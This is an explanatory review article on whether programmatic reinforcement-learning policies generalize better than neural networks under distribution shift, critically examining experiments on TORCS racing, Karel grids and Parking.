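# Do programmatic policies generalize and withstand distribution shift better than neural policies?

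## What is a programmatic policy, and what counts as generalizing?

A programmatic policy is a rule for choosing actions, written as a short program. Such policies are studied in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Most reinforcement learning methods store the learned behavior in the weights of a neural network. A smaller group of methods searches for a program instead, usually in a small language that researchers built for the task. Several influential papers from 2018 to 2021 reported that these programs keep working in environments where networks fail. Their benchmarks, which have since become standard, included TORCS (a car-racing simulator), Karel (a robot on a grid) and Parking (a car that must leave a tight space). It is harder to establish whether the programs succeed because they are programs,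 and the answer depends on what "policy" and "generalize" mean.

### Policies, returns and policy classes

Reinforcement learning describes a task as an agent acting in an environment. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and pays out a reward. The usual mathematical form is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. The return is the total reward of an episode, with later rewards shrunk by the discount:

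G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A learner searches a set of candidate policies for one with a high expected return. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) calls this set the policy class, Π. A neural network's architecture, meaning its layers and connections, defines one such class, in which every setting of the weights is a policy. A domain-specific language (DSL) defines a class through its grammar, which consists of symbols and rules for rewriting them. Every program those rules can produce is a policy in the class.

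Karel's language is small enough to describe in full. In the form that Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, use, the robot has five actions: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, pick up a marker. It also has five perception primitives, which are sensing functions built into the language. Three of them test whether the cell in front, to the left or to the right is clear, and the other two test whether a marker is present or absent on the robot's own cell. The grammar combines these with loops, if-statements and sequences. Here is one program that it allows:

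```
while not markersPresent:
    if frontIsClear:
        move
    else:
        turnLeft
```

A diagram in *Program Machine Policy* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) includes the inner if-else among its example programs. The loop around it repeats it until the robot stands on a marker. If the robot starts in the bottom-left corner of an empty 4×4 room, facing east, with a marker in the top-right corner, it moves three times to reach the east wall. There frontIsClear is false, so the robot turns left and faces north. Three more moves bring it to the marker, and the loop ends after seven actions. In a 100×100 room, the same program reaches the marker in 199 actions, because nothing in it depends on the room's width. If the marker is in the middle of the floor, however, the robot circles the walls forever.

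This program's next action depends only on the current readings, but other programs hold a little memory. Trivedi and colleagues point out that an agent can climb a staircase by repeating a short four-step behavior, which a program can write as a loop such as "turn left, move, turn right, move". The next action then depends on the current position in the loop, which can't be determined from the five readings. So "a map from observation to action" is slightly too narrow a definition for programs that run through a whole episode, and a network without memory is not quite their counterpart.

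The language also determines what the policy can observe. A Karel program has five yes-or-no readings, but one of the two marker tests is the negation of the other, so only 16 combinations are possible. A network that reads the whole grid, as one of Trivedi and colleagues' baselines does, receives 16 yes-or-no entries per square, which makes 1,024 entries on an 8×8 grid and 160,000 on a 100×100 grid. Comparing that network with a Karel program therefore varies both the form of the policy and its input.

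### Four ways to find a program

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in small steps. A program has no such gradient to follow, because swapping one token can change its whole behavior, so program synthesis (the automatic search for a program that meets a goal, here a high return) needs other methods. One method is to imitate a neural teacher. As Rajabpour and colleagues describe it, Neurally Directed Program Search records a neural policy's actions in many states, enumerates candidate programs by brute force and tunes each candidate's constants until its actions match the record. A local search then starts from the candidate with the best return. However, the teacher may behave in ways that no program in the language can reproduce. A more direct method is to search the language itself. Hill climbing starts from some program, tries neighboring programs and moves to one with a higher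 return. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024), a language model supplies the starting programs.

Trivedi and colleagues search a learned embedding instead. Their system, LEAPS, generates 50,000 random Karel programs and uses 35,000 of them to train a network that turns a program into a vector and back, with extra loss terms that push programs with similar behavior close together. To solve a task, LEAPS samples a batch of vectors, decodes each into a program, runs it, and shifts the sampling toward the vectors whose programs received the highest reward. The embedding may not help, since *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) reports that simple hill climbing over Karel programs significantly outperformed the leading methods that search such embeddings. The newest method has a large language model write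 the code. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, ask a model for a Python controller, run it for an episode of a game, return the record of play and the score to the model for revision, and keep the best controller from 20 rounds. Python's grammar excludes very little, so the class of policies is narrowed by the kind of code the language model tends to write.

### What changes between training and test

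Distribution shift is a difference between the environments in which a policy was trained and those in which it is used. A common formalism adds a context to the decision process, which is a group of settings that can alter the transition model, the reward, the starting states or how states produce observations. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) defines one distribution of contexts for training and another for evaluation. In *Explore-Go* (2024), training and test tasks come from the same distribution, so the policy is tested on new tasks of the same kind. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test is stricter because its environments lie outside what the training distribution covers.

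Some experiments fall between the two. In one of their Karel tasks, Trivedi and colleagues varied which of nine squares held a marker, which gives 512 possible layouts. They trained on as few as 5% of the layouts, about 26, and tested on all 512. Many of the test layouts are new to the robot, but the room, the goal and the effect of every action are the same as in training.

Four kinds of shift recur in this literature:

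- Larger instances keep the rules and enlarge the world, as when a Karel grid grows from 8×8 or 12×12 to 100×100.
- New geometry rearranges the world: a race track with sharper bends, or a parking space with less room between the neighboring cars.
- Changed dynamics alter what an action does. Stronger gravity is the usual example.
- Changed observations leave the world alone and alter the readings, through a faulty sensor, say, or a different camera.

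Handling a new goal would be another kind of generalization, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats separately and calls "task generalisation". The goal stays fixed in TORCS, Karel and Parking.

The wall-following program above handles some of these changes and fails on others, so one word should not cover them all. It works in a larger room but fails when the geometry changes so that the marker is in the middle of the floor. Its response to changed dynamics depends on the change. It still works on a slippery floor where some moves fail, because it checks whether the front is clear before every action. But if "turn left" came to mean a half-turn, the robot would move back and forth along one wall and never reach the marker. If the front sensor jammed at "clear", the robot would push against the first wall indefinitely.

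The size of a shift also depends on the policy's input, so the same change to the world can be a drastic shift for one policy and almost none for another. Enlarging the grid makes the full-grid network's input more than 150 times as large, while the five Karel readings stay much the same.

### Zero-shot transfer and refitting

Zero-shot transfer means running the policy in the changed environment with no further training or tuning. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* uses this restriction to distinguish zero-shot generalization from transfer learning and meta-learning. The distinction blurs easily for programs, because one can adjust a program's numbers and leave the rest of its text unchanged.

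Ahmed and colleagues test zero-shot transfer and refitting separately. They had a language model write controllers for the standard version of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must flap through gaps between pipes. To measure zero-shot transfer, they ran the unaltered controllers under eight changes to gravity, drag, flap strength, pipe speed and gap width. All three of their best controllers survived to the 20,000-step limit under stronger gravity, under drag, under a rise in gravity partway through the episode and with a narrower gap. In five cases the unaltered controller failed. The researchers then refitted the program's constants, but not its structure, using feedback from the changed game. This restored full survival in three of the five cases and improved the other two. Refitting was not enough when gravity was reversed, because that change requires a different program. Since the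 refitted controllers have practiced in the test environment, their scores should be compared with those of a network given the same amount of extra training there.

A single table can mix results from retrained policies and policies carried over unchanged. When Trivedi and colleagues moved to 100×100 grids, their full-grid network could not accept the larger input, so they retrained it from scratch and carried the other policies over unchanged. That network's score measures whether it can learn the large task, not whether its skill on the small task carries over. Their appendix adds a zero-shot test of a fully convolutional network, which accepts grids of any size.

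### Yardsticks that disagree

Programmatic policies can do better on one reasonable measure and neural policies on another, even when the shift and the procedure are fixed. Rajabpour and colleagues found a clear example in Parking, where they trained 30 state-machine programs and 15 neural networks and tested each on 100 starting positions.

| | Mean success in training | Mean success in test | Train-test gap | Share of models that solve all 100 test starts |
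|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-machine programs | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Neural networks | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

The programs have a much smaller train-test gap, but the networks have a slightly higher mean test score. The gap alone is a poor guide because a policy that fails everywhere has a gap of zero, and the programs' gap is small here largely because they scored low in training. The mean test score doesn't show how success varies between networks. The networks' mean of 0.18 could come from each network solving 18 starts in 100, or from a few solving nearly all of them and many solving none.

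The share of trained models that solve every test case is the closest measure of whether any run found a rule that works throughout. Programs do better on this measure, but the counts are very small. Two of 30 programs solved every case, and none of 15 networks did. If networks succeeded at the same rate as programs, 15 runs would still produce no success about 36% of the time.

The comparison changes again if we count only the models that solved all 100 training starts. Six networks and two programs did, and of these eight, only the two programs also solved all the test starts. If the two successes had fallen at random among the eight models, both would have gone to programs one time in 28. That is suggestive, but trying several measures after seeing the results makes it more likely that one will look suggestive by chance. Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that the programs generalized slightly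 better than the networks in Parking, but that the task is hard for both kinds of policy, whichever measure is used.

### A question that evidence can answer

We can test whether programs generalize better than networks only if the comparison keeps the task, information and reward the same, varies the policy class, and measures performance under a specified shift with a specified metric. Keeping the first three the same rules out other explanations for a difference in performance. If the program reads five sensors and the network reads the whole grid, the difference in input may explain the result. If one car drives faster than another because it optimizes the reward more fully, its speed may explain why it crashes on a sharper bend. Trivedi and colleagues addressed part of this problem by including a network that received the same five perceptions as their programs.

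Researchers train networks by gradient descent and find programs by enumeration, hill climbing or sampling, so every comparison changes the search method along with the policy class. In *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, the 2026 conference version of their paper, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues therefore separate expressivity (whether the policy class contains a policy that generalizes) from discoverability (whether the learning method can find it). A network's failure on a larger grid is not enough to tell which is lacking, because its class may contain no policy that would have worked, or gradient descent may have settled on a different policy that earned just as much reward in training.

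## What did the first experiments report?

The claim that programs generalize better than networks goes back largely to four papers from 2018 to 2021. Two use car racing in TORCS, one uses parking and other control tasks, and one uses Karel. Each paired a small programming language with its own search method and compared the resulting programs with networks trained by standard deep reinforcement learning.

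### Racing with switched controllers

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, wanted driving policies that people could read. They used the practice mode of TORCS, which leaves out race strategy such as pit stops, and worked with 29 sensors and two outputs, steering and acceleration. Their language relies on a standard device from control engineering, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. A PID controller compares a sensor reading with a target and corrects the error using its present size, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. In simplified form, the grammar is:

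```
P = target - latest reading
I = sum of (target - reading) over the last five readings
D = previous reading - latest reading
C = c1*P + c2*I + c3*D
E = C   or   if B then E else E
```

The search chooses the sensors and the constants. The last line allows a program to switch between controllers depending on B, a test on the latest sensor readings, such as whether a weighted sum of them exceeds zero. The researchers call this kind of restricted grammar a sketch.

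One acceleration program that the search found reads only two of the 29 sensors, the car's position across the track and its engine speed. The target engine speed is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly on the center line and 0.40 otherwise. The program outputs 3.97·P + 0.01·I + 48.79·D, where P is the error (the target minus the current engine speed), I is the sum of the error over time, and D is its latest change. If the car is off center and its engine speed has held steady at 0.30, the error is 0.10 and the output is about 0.40, so the car accelerates. If the engine speed has instead just risen from 0.29 to 0.30, the D term contributes about −0.49 and the output drops to about −0.09, so the program eases off before the engine reaches the target speed. The program has no term for the shape of the road ahead, so the target is nearly the same on a straight as before a bend.

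Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS) finds such programs by imitating a trained network. After each round, it drives a lap with the current program, computes what the network would have done at every step, and adds those actions to the examples it imitates. It needs these extra examples because a half-finished program soon steers the car into positions that the network never visits on its own laps. Without this step, the search found no program in twelve hours that could complete a race on either training track, CG-Speedway-1 or the harder Aalborg. It also failed on both tracks when the researchers removed the sketch and searched their full policy language. Removing the if-statements mattered much less, raising lap times from 1:01.56 to 1:01.60 on CG-Speedway-1 and from 2:38.87 to 2:45.13 on Aalborg.

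To test generalization, the researchers took the policies from each training track and raced them, unchanged, on two other tracks of comparable difficulty.

| Trained on | Raced on | Program (lap time) | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG-Speedway-1 | 1:01.56 | 0:54.27 |
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG track 2 (unseen) | 1:40.57 | crashed after 1,608 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road (unseen) | 1:51.59 | crashed after 1,902 m |
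| Aalborg | Aalborg | 2:38.87 | 1:49.66 |
| Aalborg | Alpine 2 (unseen) | 3:16.68 | crashed after 1,688 m |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen (unseen) | 3:19.77 | crashed after 3,232 m |

The network was faster on both training tracks but crashed on all four unseen ones, while the program finished every track. On Aalborg, one of the training tracks, the program's lap took about 45% longer than the network's. The sample of networks was small, though its exact size is unclear. Verma and colleagues refer to a single neural agent, whereas Rajabpour and colleagues describe the distances as averages over three trained models, all of which crashed.

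A second test changed the observations instead of the track. The researchers randomly blocked the engine-speed and track-position sensors, which the programs depend on. With a blocking probability of 50% on CG-Speedway-1, the program drove 1,976 meters before crashing and the network drove 21. At 90%, the program drove 200 meters and the network 17. This is surprising, because blocking those sensors should have hurt the programs most. The network also steered more abruptly in normal driving on CG-Speedway-1, where the standard deviation of its steering actions was 0.60, compared with 0.13 for the program.

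### A loop between program and network

To narrow the gap between the neural teacher and the program that imitates it, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the one-off imitation with a loop called PROPEL. Its language is a simplified version of the earlier one, with complete PID controllers as ready-made parts. Each round has two steps:

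1. PROPEL holds the current program π fixed and adds a small neural correction f, so that the action in state s is π(s) + λf(s), with λ between 0 and 1. It trains f by gradient descent.
2. It then searches the language for a program that imitates this combined policy. That program becomes the new π.

Because the correction is small, the policy to imitate stays close to something the language can express. The researchers also proved a bound on how far the programs found over T rounds can fall short of the best program in the language, π*:

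average of J(π₁), …, J(π_T) − J(π*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β)

Here J is a policy's expected cost, and the bound holds for the expected value of the left-hand side. The variance of the gradient estimates is at most σ², their bias is β, and the error of the imitation step is ε. The proof assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy. The bound applies to cost in the training environment, so it gives no guarantee for an unseen track.

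In experiments much larger than those of 2018, the researchers trained policies on each of five tracks with 25 random seeds and reported median lap times, counting a crash as an infinitely long lap. On three of the training tracks the networks were faster than the PID programs, for example 101 seconds against 147 on Aalborg. But 40% of the networks crashed on Aalborg, 68% on Ruudskogen and 92% on Alpine-2, compared with 12%, 16% and 16% of PROPEL's programs. The researchers also reran NDPS for comparison, and its programs crashed exactly as often as the networks they imitated.

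Each policy then raced on the four tracks it had not seen. The table below gives the program's median lap time in seconds, followed by the network's. "Crash" means that more than half of the seeds crashed.

| Trained on | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | – | 124 / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash |
| E-Road | 102 / 92 | – | crash / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash |
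| Aalborg | 201 / 91 | 228 / crash | – | 217 / crash | crash / crash |
| Ruudskogen | 131 / crash | 135 / crash | crash / crash | – | crash / crash |
| Alpine-2 | 222 / crash | 231 / crash | 184 / crash | crash / crash | – |

The programs finished in 10 of the 20 pairings and the networks in two. In both of those, the network was faster than the program, and in one it took less than half the time. Eight of the networks' 18 failures came from networks trained on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2. Most of these networks could not complete even their own training track, so their results show a failure to learn and are little evidence about transfer. In the remaining 12 pairings, the programs finished five times and the networks twice, which is still an advantage for the programs but a smaller one than in the full table.

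The table also weakens the 2018 result. In the earlier paper, a program trained on Aalborg finished Alpine 2. With 25 seeds and a better search method, most programs trained on Aalborg crashed on Alpine 2, and no policy trained on another track, programmatic or neural, reliably finished it.

Verma and colleagues also ran PROPEL with regression trees instead of PID controllers. A regression tree chooses an output through a sequence of threshold tests. The trees were about as fast as the networks on G-Track (78.3 seconds against 78.8) and faster on E-Road (79.4 against 89.7). On unseen tracks, they generalized better than the networks but worse than the PID programs, which drove more slowly. These experiments can't separate the effect of speed on generalization from the effect of the policy language.

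### State machines for parking and other control tasks

The racing programs do not record their progress through a task. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) wanted policies that could repeat a maneuver as many times as a new environment requires, which they call inductive generalization. They represented a policy as a state machine with a few modes, each with its own rule for acting, and conditions for switching between modes. The rules are constants or simple proportional controls, and the conditions are threshold tests on single observations, joined by "and" or "or".

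This form suits repetitive tasks such as parking, where a tighter space requires more back-and-forth moves. The learned machine drives the car forward and to the left until it is within 0.31 meters of the car in front, then reverses to the right until it is within 0.33 meters of the car behind. It alternates between these two modes without a fixed number of repetitions. When the car has cleared the space, a third mode straightens it.

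Such machines are hard to optimize directly, so the researchers used a teacher and a student. For each sampled starting position xₖ, the teacher computes a fixed sequence of actions and durations, τₖ. The student is the state machine π, which must reproduce these sequences. The two alternate:

- Teacher: choose τₖ to maximize λR(τ) + log p(τ | π, xₖ)
- Student: choose π to maximize Σₖ log p(τₖ | π, xₖ)

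R is zero when the car stays safe and reaches its goal, and negative otherwise. The second term in the teacher's objective rewards sequences the current student is likely to produce, and λ balances the two aims. In an illustration with two starting positions, the teacher's sequences scored 0 from the start. The student scored −0.30 and −0.36 after the first round, and −0.15 and −0.04 after the second.

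Inala and colleagues compared the state machines with neural networks on eight tasks. They charted success rates on the main six without printing the values, but described the pattern in words. The state machines generalized on all eight tasks, with some late collisions in the two quadcopter tasks, while the ordinary feed-forward networks generalized on four.

| Task | Training range | Test range | Did the network generalize? |
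|---|---|---|---|
| Parking: distance between the other cars | 12–13.5 m | 11–12 m | no |
| Quadcopter, visible obstacles: course length | 40 m | 80 m | no |
| Quadcopter, hidden periodic obstacles: course length | 60 m | 120 m | no, and weak in training |
| Cart-pole (balance a pole on a cart): time; pole length | 5 s; 0.5 | 300 s; 1.0 | no |
| Pendulum: mass | 1–1.5 kg | 1.5–5 kg | yes |
| Swimmer: length of body segments | 1 | 0.75 | yes |
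| Acrobot (swing up a two-link arm): masses | 0.2–0.5 | 0.5–2 | yes |
| Mountain car (climb a hill with a weak engine): power | 0.0005–0.0015 | 0.0003–0.0005 | yes |

The networks generalized when only a physical constant changed, even when the pendulum's mass more than tripled, but failed when the test required a longer run or, in parking, more repetitions. This fits the researchers' idea that a compact loop helps with repeated behavior, and it counts against a general claim that networks fail under distribution shift. Where both policies generalized, the state machines were not always better. The swimmer covered ten units in about 35 seconds with the state machine and 45 with the network, but in the mountain-car test the network reached the goal in 215 seconds and the state machine took 290.

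Two further results suggest that the learning method matters as much as the form of the policy. When the researchers optimized state machines directly, without the teacher, the machines did poorly even in training. The researchers also extended the parking network's training range until it covered the tight spaces of the test. The network's test performance rose at first, then declined because it was also doing worse in training. Extrapolation can't explain the poor results at the full range, since the network had trained on spaces as tight as those in the test.

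The figures on the six main tasks are also for selected policies, because the researchers trained five policies per method on each task and reported the one that did best in training. In parking, the selected state machine solved every test case. The average across Rajabpour and colleagues' 30 machines was far lower, so the method can find an excellent policy but doesn't often do so.

### Karel on a 100×100 grid

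Trivedi and colleagues objected that earlier languages were too narrow, because decision trees cannot express loops and the racing programs depend on templates made for the task. Their system, LEAPS, can combine loops and conditions freely. They trained on small grids (8×8 for Maze and 12×12 for StairClimber) and ran the resulting programs unchanged on 100×100 grids.

In StairClimber the robot climbs to a marker at the goal, and in Maze it must find its way to one. In TopOff it earns reward for adding markers where there are some already, in FourCorner it must visit each corner, and in Harvester it must collect a marker from every square. The next table gives the average return on the small grid and then on the large one. A return of 1.00 is a complete solution. The full-grid network's second score comes from retraining it on the large grid. The five-reading network is recurrent, which means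 it has memory.

| Task | LEAPS program | Full-grid network | Five-reading network |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.15 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.37 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 |

In the first two rows, which appear in the main text of the LEAPS paper, the programs look far better than the networks. The other three rows are much less one-sided. On TopOff, the program and the five-reading network each lost about three quarters of their return. On FourCorner, neither lost any, though both varied widely between seeds. On Harvester, every policy's return fell to almost nothing, and the full-grid network had scored twice as high as the program on the small grid.

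Maze gives the clearest evidence that programs generalize better. The program and the five-reading network received the same readings and both solved the small version, but only the program solved the large one. StairClimber is weaker evidence because the five-reading network had barely learned the task.

LEAPS's failures show that a program can depend on the size of its training grid. Karel's language has one loop that runs until a sensor reading changes and another that repeats a fixed number of times, up to 19. A program that crosses a room with the first loop works at any width, but one that uses the second may stop partway across a larger room. This may explain some of LEAPS's drop in performance on TopOff and Harvester. Harvester was already difficult for LEAPS on the small grid, because the researchers' hand-written solution is longer and more complex than most of the random programs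 from which LEAPS learned its embedding.

Trivedi and colleagues also tested a decision-tree policy trained to imitate a neural teacher. It scored 0.02 on the small StairClimber and 0.00 on the large one, and its score on Maze fell from 0.69 to 0.10. They attribute its poor result on StairClimber to its lack of loops. A decision tree is also a programmatic policy, so LEAPS's good results on these two tasks do not extend to programs in general.

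### What the authors concluded, and what differed

All four papers concluded that their programs generalized better than neural policies, but three qualified the claim. In 2018, Verma and colleagues described the programs as robust and easy to transfer "assuming a well-designed sketch". The PROPEL paper acknowledged that generalization "still leaves much room for improvement". Inala and colleagues limited their claim to tasks that a simple repeated behavior can solve, and none of their machines needed more than four modes. Trivedi and colleagues claimed more broadly that LEAPS produces policies "more interpretable and generalizable" than those of deep reinforcement learning.

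In the racing experiments of 2018, the program and the network had the same reward and the same sensors available, but the printed programs used only two sensors, while the network took all 29 as input. The network also earned more reward per step on the training tracks and drove faster. Neither racing paper included a network that drove as slowly as the PID programs, or one restricted to the sensors those programs used. PROPEL added another difference by starting its search from a simple hand-written controller that could already finish every track.

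In the parking experiment, the differences between the state machine and the network were mostly in training. The state machine's teacher had a model of how the car moves, whereas the network learned by trial and error over ten million steps. The teacher also worked directly from the goal and the safety condition, but for the network the researchers had to design a reward that balanced the two. They tried five penalties for unsafe driving and chose 10. They justified the comparison by arguing that most of the networks did nearly perfectly in training, so only the test scores were in question. But many ways of driving can do well in training, and the reward influences which one the network learns.

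Programmatic and neural policies had the most closely matched inputs in Karel, because of the five-reading network. But LEAPS began each task with its embedding of random programs, many of them with loops, and that network began with nothing comparable. To compensate, Trivedi and colleagues trained some networks on the other Karel tasks beforehand and gave others a store of action sequences recorded from the random programs. Neither version outscored the plain five-reading network on any small-grid task. These results make it less likely that prior experience alone explains LEAPS's success, though the recorded actions leave out the loops and conditions that produced them. Rajabpour and colleagues later returned to TORCS, Karel and Parking and changed what the networks observed and what the reward encouraged.

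## Does the advantage survive when neural policies get similar inputs and a more cautious reward?

The advantage mostly disappears, at least in racing and Karel. Rajabpour and colleagues gave racing networks a reward that favors careful driving, and most of the networks that learned their training track also finished the unseen tracks. In Karel, they gave a small network its last action and the local readings that the programs use. It solved four of the five tasks on the 100×100 grid, whereas LEAPS's programs had solved two. In parking, however, two state machines solved every test case and no network did.

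### A reward that makes the car slow down

The racing networks of 2018 were faster than the programs on their training tracks and crashed on all the others. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the speed explained the crashes. A network that can take its whole training track fast never has to learn to brake, so the first sharp bend it meets may be on the test track. To check this, they changed one number, β, in the reward. At every step the car earns

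r = v · (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|)

Here v is the car's speed, θ is the angle between its heading and the direction of the track, and d is its distance from the center line. The first term rewards progress along the track, and the other two penalize sideways motion and distance from the center. The original reward has β = 1, and the cautious one has β = 0.5.

Suppose the car is on the center line (d = 0) but points 30° away from the track's direction. With β = 1, the bracket is 0.87 − 0.50 = 0.37, so going faster raises the reward. With β = 0.5, it is 0.43 − 0.50 = −0.07, so going faster lowers the reward. The angle beyond which going faster lowers the reward drops from 45° to about 27°.

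Nothing in the formula penalizes speed as such, and on a straight both versions reward going faster. The difference shows in bends, where a fast car can't hold its line. Imagine a bend that the car can take at speed 100 while pointing 30° off, or at speed 40 while pointing 10° off:

| | Speed 100, 30° off | Speed 40, 10° off |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 36.6 per step | 32.4 per step |
| β = 0.5 | −6.7 per step | 12.8 per step |

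Replacing the original reward with the cautious one makes braking score higher than the fast line. The cautious reward has the same best policy as the original reward with both penalties doubled, because it is half that reward.

Rajabpour and colleagues trained the cautious networks with the algorithm used in the 2018 paper, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which suits continuous controls such as steering. The networks still received input from all 29 sensors. Thirty networks trained on G-Track-1 (called CG-Speedway-1 in the 2018 paper) and 15 on the harder Aalborg. Only those that could complete laps of their training track were tested on unseen tracks. For these networks, Rajabpour and colleagues report transfer rates from G-Track-1 of 76% and 69%, which correspond to 10 and 9 out of 13.

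| Trained on | Learned the training track | Unseen track | Finished it | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 | 13 of 30 | G-Track-2 | 10 of 13 | 33% |
| G-Track-1 | 13 of 30 | E-Road | 9 of 13 | 30% |
| Aalborg | 4 of 15 | Alpine-2 | 4 of 4 | 27% |
| Aalborg | 4 of 15 | Ruudskogen | 4 of 4 | 27% |

The rate among networks that learned their own track measures how often competent driving carries over to a new track, while the rate among all runs measures how likely a single training run is to produce a car that can drive both. The first rate, which is higher, matters more to an engineer who can train several networks, because the engineer can discard those that fail on the training track without testing them on a new one. Training one that succeeds on its own track takes about 2.3 runs on G-Track-1 and almost four on Aalborg.

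Even among the competent networks, three crashed on G-Track-2 and four on E-Road, while the program finished both tracks with all three of its random seeds. Three seeds are too few to establish a difference, because if programs succeeded at the networks' G-Track-2 rate of 10 in 13, all three would finish about 46% of the time. The perfect record from Aalborg is also a small sample, since a network that transferred only half the time would succeed in all four cases once in 16 tries.

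The change in β very probably contributed to the improvement. All three networks with the original reward crashed on every unseen track. If they had shared the cautious networks' 10-in-13 chance of finishing G-Track-2, all three would have crashed there only about 1% of the time. However, the crash distances that Rajabpour and colleagues list for β = 1 are those published in 2018, so the two groups of networks may differ in more than the reward. For instance, the newer networks trained with a small penalty on the size of their weights. Rajabpour and colleagues also show recordings from E-Road in which a car with the original reward crashes and one with the cautious reward finishes. These recordings support an effect of the reward, but they are weaker evidence than a matched set of 30 runs would be.

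Lap times on the training tracks rose as β fell and the reward became more cautious. Learning may also have become harder, since only 27% of the networks trained with the cautious reward mastered Aalborg, compared with 60% of the networks in the 2019 experiments of Verma and colleagues. The two set-ups differ in other ways, though, so the reward may not be the reason.

Rajabpour and colleagues also conjecture that the racing programs transferred because the search that produced them optimized the reward poorly, and that programs as fast as the networks on the training tracks would crash on new tracks too. They did not test this, and the 2019 regression trees provide mixed evidence. The trees transferred less well than the slower PID programs, as the conjecture predicts, but better than the networks, which were about as fast as the trees on G-Track. Speed probably explains much of the difference,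 but not all of it.

### A small network on a large Karel grid

In Karel, Rajabpour and colleagues changed the neural policy's input and architecture but kept the same tasks. Their network has one small hidden layer and receives the same readings as a Karel program, plus its own previous action. They trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

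The previous action is necessary because two situations can produce the same readings and call for different actions. Rajabpour and colleagues give the example of a robot on a staircase, whose readings can be the same on the way up and on the way down. The problem already arises on the way up. Take a staircase that rises to the east, with open space above it. To climb one step, the robot goes through four situations:

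| Situation | Front | Left | Right | Previous action | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the step | wall | clear | wall | move | turn left |
| Facing north, step on the right | clear | clear | wall | turn left | move |
| One cell higher, facing north | clear | clear | clear | move | turn right |
| Facing east, above the step | clear | clear | clear | turn right | move |

The last two rows have identical readings, so a fixed rule without memory must give the same action in both. If that action is "move", the robot heads off north into the open space, and if it is "turn right", the robot spins on the spot. The previous action distinguishes the two rows. A looping program doesn't need this input, because its position in the loop carries the same information.

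With this input, the network's average return was 1.00 on StairClimber, Maze, TopOff and FourCorner, on both the small training grids and 100×100 grids. The averages cover 30 random seeds with ten starting states each, and the standard deviation on the large grids was 0.00 for all four tasks. The programs that Trivedi and colleagues found with LEAPS matched the network on StairClimber and Maze, but scored 0.21 on TopOff and 0.45 on FourCorner on the large grids. Neither the network nor LEAPS generalized on Harvester, where the network's return fell from 0.59 on the small grid to 0.04 on the large one.

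These scores show less extrapolation than the jump in grid size suggests. With 16 possible combinations of readings and five possible previous actions, the network can receive only about 80 different inputs, so any deterministic policy is equivalent to a lookup table with about 80 rows. A wall looks the same to this robot in a room of any size, so a small room can produce nearly all the inputs that a large one does.

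The training also covered those inputs thoroughly. For StairClimber, TopOff and FourCorner, Rajabpour and colleagues trained on every possible placement of the robot and the goal. For Maze, which has too many layouts to list, they used five random mazes and put the goal at every position in each. A network trained on only a handful of starts might not have learned some of the 80 rows.

Local readings alone don't explain the success, because the recurrent network from the LEAPS experiments had the same perceptions and still fell from 1.00 to 0.04 on Maze. Its memory is a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which carries continuous values from step to step. Rajabpour and colleagues attribute its failure to such networks being harder to train. Episode length may also matter. A large maze takes far more steps than a small one, and over those steps the LSTM's values can drift to levels that never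 occurred in training, whereas "the previous action" always has one of five values.

The new network differs from the LSTM baseline in several other ways, so we can't tell from this experiment which change improved generalization. Rajabpour and colleagues searched 216 combinations of learning rate, network size and other settings, with three seeds each, and chose the one with the best average return across the five tasks. They mention four other combinations that also generalized fully on four tasks, so the result doesn't depend on a single combination. But if those were the only ones, most combinations did not generalize that well. They copied the LEAPS, LSTM and full-grid results from the 2021 paper without rerunning them, and those baselines may have had less tuning.

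The experiment shows that a network can equal or beat the programs LEAPS finds, but not that it can equal the best programs in Karel's language. LEAPS's low scores on TopOff and FourCorner may reflect a weak search through that language, since hill climbing got better results in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*.

The step limits affect how to read two of the scores. On the large Maze, the robot had 100,000 steps to cross a grid of 10,000 squares, so it could score 1.00 with any reliable route, even a very long one along the walls. On the large Harvester, it had only 10,000 steps. Collecting a marker takes one action and reaching the next square takes at least one more, so even a perfect robot could clear only about half of the grid. If the return is the share of markers collected, the highest possible score was about 0.5, and the network's 0.04 is still poor compared with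 that.

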